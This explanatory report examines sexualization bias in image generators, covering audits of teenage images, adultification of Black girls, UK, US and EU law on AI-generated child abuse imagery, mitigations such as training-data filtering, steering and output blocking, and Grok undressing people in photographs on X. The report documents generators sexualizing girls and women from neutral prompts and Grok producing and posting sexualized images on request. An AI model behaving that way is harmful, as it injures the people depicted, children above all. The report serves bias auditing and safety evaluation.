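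Skin tone bias in NSFW Detector probably didn't produce the high Latin American scores. Leu and colleagues found that, on real photographs, the tool wrongly flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. Ethiopia's low score also suggests that dark skin doesn't raise the detector's scores. But Leu and colleagues measured the "porn" score, not the "sexy" score. The same bias could also make the tool miss sexualized pictures of darker-skinned women, so Ethiopia's 0.14 may be too low.

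DeepFace's errors in classifying gender also differ by race. Doh and colleagues report that DeepFace correctly identified the gender of 61% of the Asian women, 56% of the White women and 33% of the Black women that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from prompts that named only race and gender. An auditor who used DeepFace to sort images from prompts such as "a Black person" would count about two-thirds of the Black women as men. If the generator sexualized those women, the error would lower the measured gender gap for Black people in particular, and subtracting another group's gap would not remove the error.

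Naming gender in the prompt avoids that error, but the auditor still has to check the NSFW classifier against human labels for every combination of race and gender. With six racial groups and two genders, even 100 images per combination means labeling 1,200 images. The sample should include women from each group in swimwear, office clothes and traditional dress, so that the auditor doesn't mistake an effect of clothing for an effect of skin tone.

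## Girls, age cues and the legal limits on measurement

Age, like race, can change the gender gap, but auditors can't study it in the same way. People have to look at the images to check a classifier, and many countries ban making or possessing sexual images of minors, even computer-generated ones. Measurements for girls under 18 therefore usually lack the human check that makes other audits credible.

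### Automatic scores for teenage girls and boys

In their fourth experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4 neutral prompts that specified only a gender and an age from 12 to 18. Each generator made 100 images for every combination, for a total of 2,800. NSFW Detector scored the images automatically.

Across all ages tested, the share of images of girls that the detector classified as "sexy" peaked at 73% with VQGAN-CLIP and 42% with Stable Diffusion. For boys, it never exceeded 9% with either generator. Both systems are now several generations old, so these rates don't describe current products. They also don't measure how many images were illegal, because the detector's "sexy" category doesn't match any legal definition.

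Chance can't explain the gap between girls and boys. Even 42% against 9% is a difference of 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 44. The accuracy of the rates themselves is much less clear. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not look at any image for ages under 18. They checked the detector only at 18, so it has not been validated at the ages for which the finding is most serious.

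VQGAN-CLIP's rate for girls rose over the teenage years to 73% at 17, then fell to 47% at 18. The 26-point drop has a 95% interval of about 13 to 39 points, so it is probably real. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that CLIP may associate ages 16 and 17 with particularly sexual connotations, but say they can't explain the drop without examining the images.

The detector may also have worked differently at different ages. At 18, it caught between 53% and 63% of the female images that the two human raters considered sexualized, depending on the rater. If it had caught 63% at 17 and made no false positives, the true rate would have been

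$$\frac{0.73}{0.63} \approx 116\%$$

which is impossible. With 53%, the result is even higher, at about 138%. Sampling error could account for the excess by one rater's standard, but hardly by the other's. The detector therefore probably either caught a larger share of the sexualized images at 17 or wrongly flagged more harmless ones. In the first case, the true rate may have been about the same at both ages. In the second, it was lower at 17 than the published figure suggests.

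These doubts apply more to the size of the gap than to its direction. For the detector alone to produce a gap of over 60 points, it would have to flag most of the harmless pictures of girls and almost none of those of boys. Neither the check at 18 nor Leu and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs suggest errors that large.

### Black girls depicted as older than White girls

Some adults perceive Black girls as more mature, less innocent and more sexual than White girls of the same age. Researchers call this adultification, and it can lead to harsher punishment at school. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested for this bias in both kinds of model.

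Castleman and Korolova collected 360 images from each of four generators, using prompts that asked for clothed Black and White girls of 10, 14 and 18. The prompts also included words about the girls' attractiveness, so they were less neutral than those of Wolfe and colleagues. Castleman and Korolova tried automatic scoring, including CLIP scores, but found that it didn't describe the images faithfully, so they recruited 192 people in the United States, with equal numbers of women and men and of four broad racial groups. Six people estimated each girl's age and rated how revealing her clothes were on a five-point scale.

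This table gives the average estimated age of the Black girls minus that of the White girls, in years. Asterisks mark *p* < 0.05.

| Age in prompt | Meta's generator | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2* | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2* | +3.5* | +2.5* | −0.5 |

Playground also drew Black girls in clothes that people rated 0.5 to 0.8 points more revealing, and the difference was significant at all three ages. For Meta's generator, the difference was 0.2 to 0.3 points and significant at only one age. The other two generators showed no significant difference in clothing.

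Castleman and Korolova conclude that two of the four generators show adultification. The clothing evidence supports this well for Playground. The evidence on apparent age is weaker than the headline figures of 2.2 and 3.5 years suggest, because both come from prompts for 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. In the prompts for minors, Black girls looked significantly older in only one of eight comparisons, and significantly younger in another.

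Castleman and Korolova acknowledge that the people who judged the images might themselves adultify Black girls. They point to high agreement between raters, but a shared bias could also produce that agreement. The differences between generators are better evidence against such a bias, because if the raters added a year or two to every Black girl's age, the estimates should have shifted upwards for all four generators, and for some they didn't. Researchers could measure the raters' bias directly by showing them ordinary photographs of girls whose ages are known.

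In the language-model tests, each model generated profiles for two girls whose names suggested different races, then assigned an outcome to each. The bias score is the share of Black girls who received the outcome associated with adultification minus the share of White girls who did. GPT-4o scored 0.16 for harsher school punishment, 0.14 for greater intimacy on a date and 0.20 for needing a test for sexually transmitted infections. If the model assigned the test to exactly one girl in each pair, a score of 0.20 means it assigned the test to the Black girl 60% of the time.

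Llama 3.1 70B showed significant bias in school punishment and dating but not in medical testing, while the smaller Llama and the older GPT-3.5 showed little bias overall. No model was significantly more likely to presume the Black girl guilty of a crime. GPT-4o gave Black girls lower ratings than White girls when asked directly about traits such as maturity, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the bias in its decisions.

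The study included no boys, so it can show whether a generator treats Black and White girls differently, but not whether the gender gap is larger for Black children. A finding of no racial difference could also mean that the generator sexualizes both groups of girls equally.

### What the law covers

The US Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual child pornography in 2002. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which defines child pornography to include computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The Act also created a separate offence for obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor doesn't exist.

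The Act did not exempt research or safety testing. A person who has fewer than three images has a defence to a possession charge if they promptly destroyed or reported them, but researchers whose audit makes hundreds could not rely on it. They might argue that their images are not obscene because the legal test protects work with serious scientific value, but they would be making that argument after being charged.

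The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse also covers realistic images that show no real child. Its preamble allows member states to create defences for medical, scientific or similar purposes, so the same audit could be lawful in one country and a crime in another.

The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated sexual images of children was already illegal before the Act. The Protection of Children Act 1978 allows a "legitimate reason" as a defence to possessing or showing such an image, but not to making one. This is a particular problem for auditors, because testing a generator means making images.

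The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a model "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. According to the government's factsheet, it targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general, so possessing an ordinary image generator should remain lawful.

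The Act also allows ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. The list of offences that the defence can cover came into force on 29 June 2026. It includes making and possessing indecent images of children, and some offences involving adults, such as creating fake intimate images. Testers are protected only if regulations create the defence and they hold an authorisation.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains how ministers planned to use the power:

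- Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but ministers could then authorise individual testers without a vote.
- Authorisations could carry conditions and fees, and breaking a condition could be a crime punishable by a fine.
- Testers could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology to create illegal images, or whether it was capable of creating them.

A bias audit could fit this definition, because it also tests whether a generator can produce such images. But its main purpose is to compare how often harmless prompts lead to sexualized images of girls and boys. Ministers might reasonably decide that a tester needs to know only whether the generator can produce the images.

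### Arguments for and against a testing exemption

The government mainly argues that developers can't tell when a safeguard fails, or whether a repair has worked, if the test itself is a crime. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) quotes a minister telling the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy". The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, adds in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating an illegal image. The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues makes this concern realistic because its prompts asked for nothing sexual.

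The foundation also counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. These figures show a growing problem, though better detection could explain part of the rise. According to *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* in Today's Family Lawyer, girls appeared in 94% of the illegal AI images the foundation found in 2025. That share reflects both what offenders asked for and what the models tend to generate, so it can't replace an audit with matched prompts.

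The most serious objection is that a test can create the material it is meant to prevent. A generated image may resemble a real child, since the model may have learned from photographs of real children. Olivia Snow tested Lensa with her own childhood photographs. Staff may have to view the images, and stored copies could leak. An exemption could also attract people who want access to the material, so vetting is essential. The government acknowledged that an authorised tester might break the safety conditions, and wanted the option of fines for that reason.

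The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners think the UK plan doesn't go far enough. One quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* wanted a "mandatory duty" on developers to use it. Without such a duty, the developers with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to volunteer. The testers' independence is another concern. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A university group that wanted to publish unfavourable results would need ministers' permission and might have to pay a fee.

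The case for an exemption is stronger for a safety test than for a measurement of bias. Testers can stop a safety test at the first illegal image, because one is enough to show that the generator needs fixing. If 300 attempts produce none, the true rate for those prompts is probably below 1%. To compare girls with boys, testers must keep generating images and count the failures. If the true rates were 40% for girls and 5% for boys, 100 images of each would include about 45 sexualized images, some of them possibly illegal. Authorised testers could reduce the harm by testing bias only after a generator has passed the safety test, when such images should be rare. The difference between girls and boys would then be smaller, but also harder to measure precisely.

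### What auditors can measure lawfully

Tests on adults come closest to the original experiment. An auditor could name ages from 25 to 65 in otherwise identical prompts and have people rate the images. Starting at 18 would be risky, because a generator may draw someone who looks younger than the stated age. A regression can then show whether the gender gap depends on age:

$$\text{log-odds of sexualized} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{age} + \beta_2\,\text{woman} + \beta_3\,(\text{age} \times \text{woman})$$

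A negative β₃ means that the difference in log-odds between women and men grows as the stated age falls. Extending that trend below 18 would be wrong, because developers may filter images of children differently and captions may describe them differently. The unexplained drop between 17 and 18 in VQGAN-CLIP's results also shows that rates can change abruptly from one age to the next.

Text-only embedding tests can include minors without generating any images. Auditors can measure whether a text encoder places phrases about girls closer to sexual phrases than it places phrases about boys, and whether the difference changes with age. This would test the suggestion that some ages have sexual connotations in CLIP. It would not show what images a generator would produce, because nobody has established that associations in embeddings predict sexualized images.

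Automatic scoring without storage solves only part of the problem. Software can generate an image, record its score and delete the image before anyone sees it. This protects staff and reduces the risk of leaks, but the software has still made the image. Keeping the output in compressed form may not help either, because British law also covers data that someone can convert into an indecent picture. Scoring without storage is therefore not clearly lawful without authorisation if the output might be illegal. Deleting every image also makes it impossible to check the classifier, so the rates would have the same weakness as those of Wolfe and colleagues.

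Authorised bodies could fill that gap. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts already assess illegal images, and could label a small random sample of flagged and unflagged images for each age and gender. They could then estimate the classifier's error rates for minors and publish corrected totals without releasing any images or prompts. Outsiders could not repeat the test, so a second authorised body should check the results.

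Training-data audits examine existing pictures. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. His methods included matching the images' digital fingerprints against those of known abuse material, so researchers didn't have to view the pictures. LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024.

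Fingerprints miss images that nobody has catalogued, so the true number could be higher. Even so, 3,200 is fewer than one in a million of the dataset's 5.85 billion pairs. The presence of these images seriously harms the children shown, whatever its effect on a model. But it is unlikely to explain why a generator sexualizes girls in response to neutral prompts, because sexual pictures of adult women are vastly more common in the data. It also can't directly explain the 73% for VQGAN-CLIP, which used OpenAI's CLIP and ImageNet instead of LAION-5B.

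Researchers found illegal images in Pick-a-Pic, which shows that generators available through a public app had produced such images. The finding doesn't show how often neutral prompts led to them, or whether PickScore learned to reward them.

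## Testing whether safety measures reduce the sexualization of women

Auditors can check images of adults by eye, so they can use them to test whether a developer's safety measures work. A successful measure would achieve three things:

- fewer sexualized images overall
- a smaller gender gap under matched neutral prompts
- no loss of ordinary images of women.

A measure can achieve one of these without the others. Suppose a generator sexualizes 30% of women and 5% of men, and a safety measure lowers both rates:

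| | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 6 |
| After | 12% | 2% | 10 points | 6 |

The measure removed 60% of the sexualized images of each gender. Users see far fewer sexualized women, but the generator is still six times as likely to sexualize a woman as a man. The gap between the two rates fell by more than half while their ratio stayed the same, so reporting only one of these results would be incomplete. Researchers should therefore publish the rates for both women and men, before and after the measure.

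These rates don't show what happened to ordinary images. Out of 100 images of women, 70 were ordinary before the change. If the measure turns 18 sexualized images into ordinary ones, 88 are now ordinary. If it blocks those 18 and also 12 ordinary ones, users get 58 ordinary images and 30 refusals. In both cases, 12 of the 100 requests still produce a sexualized image.

### Filtering the training data

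Developers can act first by removing sexual images from the data before training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this in 2022. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, had people label difficult cases, and set the threshold to catch nearly everything, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

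OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. This is a strong design because all other training settings were the same. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content when people asked for it, but its images for "a ceo" were almost exclusively of men. The unfiltered model also favoured men for this prompt, but less strongly.

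OpenAI then counted words in the captions. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. OpenAI suggests that the data may show women in sexualized contexts more often, or that the classifiers may be biased against pictures of women, but word counts alone can't distinguish between these causes.

The company's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. A small model, built on CLIP, estimated how likely each image was to come from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. The weight is

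$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the filter removes 750 of 1,000 beach pictures of women and 50 of 1,000 office pictures, each remaining beach picture should count four times and each office picture about 1.05 times. With this kind of weighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values.

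That is good evidence that reweighting restored the number of women in the data, but it doesn't show how the generator depicted them. The highest weights go to the kinds of picture that the filter removed most often, so reweighting could amplify suggestive pictures that the filter missed. OpenAI kept the weighting model simple so that it would respond to broad categories and not reproduce the filter's decisions, which should limit this effect. A count of sexualized women and men in images generated from neutral prompts, before and after reweighting, would show whether it did, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

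OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad training-data filters for this later generator and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualization, partly because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women. Looser filters keep more ordinary images of women in the training data, but they may also let in more images that are mildly sexualized.

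Models can still produce sexualized images of women after strict filtering of their training data. In the study of beauty prompts, raters found images from F-Lite, which was trained on images marked safe for work, about as sexualized as those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

### Removing a concept from a trained model

A developer can also retrain an image generator so that it no longer depicts a concept such as nudity. Researchers often test this on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 words and phrases related to topics such as violence and sexual content, and collected the prompts behind the top results.

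*SafeDiffusion-R1*, the safety-reward study mentioned earlier, reports how many nude body parts NudeNet found in images from these prompts:

| Model | Body parts detected |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 |
| Recent removal methods | 18 to 23 |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1*, most suppressive version | 15 |

The drop from 646 is very large, but the ranking among the newer methods means little, because a difference as small as 15 versus 18 could easily be due to chance.

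This count is a poor measure of the sexualization of women. It adds up detected body parts, so one explicit picture can count several times, and a woman posing in lingerie may not count at all. A total for all prompts also can't show a gender gap. If images of women produced 500 of the original 646 detections and 14 of the final 15, the total would still fall from 646 to 15, but women's share would rise from 77% to 93%.

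The count would also reach zero if the model stopped drawing people. This is a realistic concern because, in an earlier experiment with a safety reward, images of people in swimsuits became images of swimsuits laid flat. *SafeDiffusion-R1* acknowledges that such strict suppression may affect related subjects. To check for this, an auditor could run the original and altered models with the same neutral prompts and seeds, then have raters record whether each image shows the requested woman or man and whether it sexualizes them.

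### Rewriting prompts

ChatGPT rewrites prompts for DALL·E 3, expanding vague requests and removing details that break the rules. This does not change the image generator itself, so any bias in it can reappear when a prompt is not rewritten.

Ordinary prompts can also produce sexualized images, so removing sexual words isn't enough. An automatic text classifier rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images for the whole set 39% of the time. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive images from harmless prompts, such as one about a person having a picnic and one about a woman with a shocked face. OpenAI saw this for all genders but called it "particularly salient for images of women".

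Rewriting can also lower the overall rate without changing how the generator depicts anyone. People in images from DALL·E 3's early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to ask for more varied people. Suppose a generator sexualizes 20% of the women it draws and 5% of the men. If "a person" produces women 90% of the time, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 18.5\%$$

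If the rewritten prompts produce equal numbers of women and men, the overall rate falls to 12.5%, but the gender gap is still 15 points. OpenAI tested its rewriting by measuring how well the new prompts matched the diversity it wanted. This is a reasonable way to test who appears in the images, but it doesn't test how they look.

An auditor who can see the rewritten prompts could send both the original and rewritten versions to the same generator with the same seeds. The original prompts should name the person's gender, and the auditor should check that the rewritten ones keep it. Any difference in sexualization would then come from the other words that ChatGPT added or removed.

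### Steering during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion changes the image while Stable Diffusion is making it. It extends classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues add a third prediction, for a text that lists unwanted content such as "nudity" and "violence":

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \hat{\epsilon}(x) + w\,[\hat{\epsilon}(x,\text{prompt}) - \hat{\epsilon}(x) - \gamma]$$

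$$\gamma = \mu\,[\hat{\epsilon}(x,\text{unwanted text}) - \hat{\epsilon}(x)]$$

The prompt guides the image, while *γ* pushes it away from the unwanted content. The method calculates *μ* separately for each number in the half-finished image and sets it to zero where the prompt doesn't seem to lead towards that content. In most settings, it also waits several steps so that the basic composition can form first. The aim is to change only the offending part of the image.

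Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For prompts in the sexual category, two classifiers together flagged these shares:

| Setting | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| No steering | 35% |
| Weak | 23% |
| Medium | 14% |
| Strong | 9% |
| Maximum | 6% |

They estimate that the classifiers' false positive rate is about the same as the rate that remained at the maximum setting. If the false positive rate is 6%, the strong setting cut the true rate by about 90%, from 29% to 3%, rather than by the 74% calculated from the raw figures.

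But the sexual content classifier counted only exposed genitalia. Schramowski and colleagues observed that the medium safety setting tended to turn a nude into someone in, for example, a bikini, while the stronger settings added more clothing, such as a dress. Their measure counts a change from nude to bikini as a complete success, although many raters would still call the result sexualized.

Their test of nationalities comes closer to measuring bias. They used prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries and made 100 images for each:

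| | Japan | Average of 50 countries | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | over 75% nude | 35% | about 40 points | 2.1 |
| Strong setting | 12% | 9.25% | 2.75 points | 1.3 |

In this test, both the difference and the ratio between countries' rates shrank, so steering did more than reduce every country's rate by the same proportion. But countries with more nude images before steering still tended to have more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The test compares countries rather than women with men, and the word "body" in the prompt makes nudity more likely than a neutral prompt would.

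The high rate for Japan contrasts with the low "sexy" score that Japanese women received in Stable Diffusion 2.1. This contrast fits the suggestion that filtering and wording explain the low score, but it doesn't show which mattered more. Schramowski and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content from its training data. It still produced biased results more often than version 1.4 did with steering, and combining filtering with steering worked better than either alone.

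In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan informally tried Safe Latent Diffusion on the prompts that had produced NSFW images. "Sexy" scores fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.4–0.5. The gap between women's and men's scores almost certainly narrowed, because men's were already close to zero. The ratio could have risen or fallen, since they report no new scores for men. Even the lower scores exceed the average for American women without Safe Latent Diffusion. Ghosh and Caliskan are right not to treat the method as a complete solution, but they understate what it does by calling it Stable Diffusion with a safety filter, because it redraws images instead of hiding them.

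Evidence on the third outcome is limited. In an image-quality survey, about 63% of judgments rated the strongly steered image at least as good as the original. The survey used a general set of prompts, so it doesn't show whether steering preserves medical images of women or images of women in ordinary swimwear.

DALL·E 3 also steers its images, but only after its output classifier finds a racy one. The system then resubmits the prompt and uses the classifier to guide the new image away from whatever triggered it. With all its safeguards, DALL·E 3 produced racy images for 0.7% of a set of harmless but potentially leading prompts. OpenAI says the rate "dropped" to this level but doesn't give the earlier rate or separate rates for women and men. If half the prompts concerned women, the true rates could be 0.7% for both genders, or 1.4% for women and zero for men. The test also relied on OpenAI's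 own output classifiers. If the same classifier steered and scored the images, the reported rate is probably too low.

### Blocking outputs

The last measure checks the finished image and withholds it if a classifier objects.

DALL·E 3's output classifier combines CLIP's image encoder with a small scoring model. OpenAI first labelled the training images as safe or unsafe based on their prompts, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images. It then corrected the labels with a Microsoft service, using a threshold chosen by checking 1,024 images by hand. These and other changes reduced the false positive rate on one test set from 22.3% to 10.4% and raised the detection rate for the early trial's racy images from 73.5% to 93.9%.

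OpenAI didn't split these rates by gender, although it had reason to. In The Guardian's tests, a Microsoft tool rated images of women in underwear as far racier than images of men in underwear. If OpenAI used the same tool, its labels could have the same bias. The classifier might then block harmless images of women more often than those of men, and the published false positive rate wouldn't show the difference.

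An auditor shouldn't count a blocked image as a success. The user asked for an ordinary picture and got nothing, and the generator may well have drawn a sexualized one. Blocked images also aren't missing at random, because the classifier removed them for looking sexual, as happened with the 17 images that Stable Diffusion blacked out in Ghosh and Caliskan's study. The blocked images are therefore probably sexualized more often than the images that got through.

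The auditor can still calculate limits. If *n* requests lead to *b* blocked images and *k* visible sexualized ones, the share of sexualized images that the generator drew must lie between

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+b}{n}$$

The lower bound assumes that every blocked image was harmless, and the upper bound that every one was sexualized. These results are invented:

| Out of 100 requests | Women | Men |
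|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 15 | 3 |
| Visible and sexualized | 6 | 2 |
| Visible and ordinary | 79 | 95 |
| Lower bound | 6% | 2% |
| Upper bound | 21% | 5% |

The smallest possible gap is 6 − 5 = 1 point and the largest is 21 − 2 = 19 points. Dropping the blocked images would give 7.1% for women and 2.1% for men, a gap of 5 points that looks far more certain than it is. The bounds account only for uncertainty about the blocked images, so confidence intervals would widen the range.

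Examining the images the filter blocked narrows the bounds. With an open model, the auditor can turn the filter off. A company can have raters check a sample of its blocked images. If 9 of the 15 blocked images of women and 1 of the 3 blocked images of men were sexualized, the generator's rates would be 15% for women and 3% for men.

The bounds describe what the generator drew, whereas users of the finished product saw sexualized women in 6% of requests and sexualized men in 2%. Users also lost 6 ordinary images of women and 2 of men. A system card that published the first three rows of the table by gender, before and after each measure, would let readers check all three outcomes. DALL·E 3 silently redraws images it blocks, and outsiders see only the replacement, so the card should also count images that were blocked and redrawn.

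### Grok and images that users asked for

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. These users requested sexualized images, which differs from a generator sexualizing a woman when the user did not ask for it.

Several groups estimated how many sexualized images Grok produced. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 of Grok's images. The New York Times (2026) used AI models to estimate how many of Grok's images showed sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images with AI assistance. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's figures.

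| Estimate by | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them apparently women |
| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, showed sexualized women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% of 4.6 million images, or 3 million, showed sexualized men, women or children |

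Bouchaud's two percentages imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the newspaper's 41%. The campaign group's 65% is higher partly because it counts everyone, not only women. The group's definition was also broad, covering underwear, swimwear, sexual positions and bodily fluids, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. With 20,000 images, sampling error is less than one percentage point, so definitions and classifier errors matter much more.

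None of these figures measures bias under neutral prompts. The number of sexualized images depends on how many people ask for them and how often the system agrees. For women and men,

$$\frac{\text{images of women}}{\text{images of men}} = \frac{\text{requests for women}}{\text{requests for men}} \times \frac{\text{compliance for women}}{\text{compliance for men}}$$

If everyone in Bouchaud's sample who didn't look like a woman was a man, the ratio on the left is 81/19, or about 4.3. This could happen if users requested images of women 4.3 times as often as images of men and Grok complied at the same rate for both, or if users requested both equally often and Grok's compliance rate was 4.3 times as high for women. Counting the posted images can't distinguish these cases, because refused requests leave no image.

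User demand clearly affected the number of images generated. The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that output surged to nearly 600,000 images a day after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse. A few hundred determined users could therefore change the percentages even if the model stayed the same.

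Grok's permissiveness also mattered. CIR notes that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which restrict sexual content, has been far less visible. This supports basic safeguards, though Grok's images were also easier to find because it posted them publicly.

X limited the image feature to paying users on 8–9 January and added technical blocks some days later, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. AI Forensics repeated its analysis for *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This drop is strong evidence that sexualized images became less common among Grok's posts on X. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the blocks, because the paywall also changed who was requesting images, and public outrage may have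 deterred some users.

The restrictions were also incomplete. The New York Times found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own website and app continued to make sexual images, which AI Forensics found could be far more explicit than those on X. A retest limited to public posts would miss any users who had moved to the website or app.

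Testing an editing tool for bias requires matched photographs of consenting adult women and men. To measure unrequested sexualization, auditors could ask for a neutral edit, such as a new background, and check whether the tool also changes anyone's clothes or body. To measure permissiveness, they could request the same swimsuit edit for everyone and compare how often the tool complies. Auditors should run both tests before and after any new restriction, on the website and app as well as on X, and record refusals separately for women and men.
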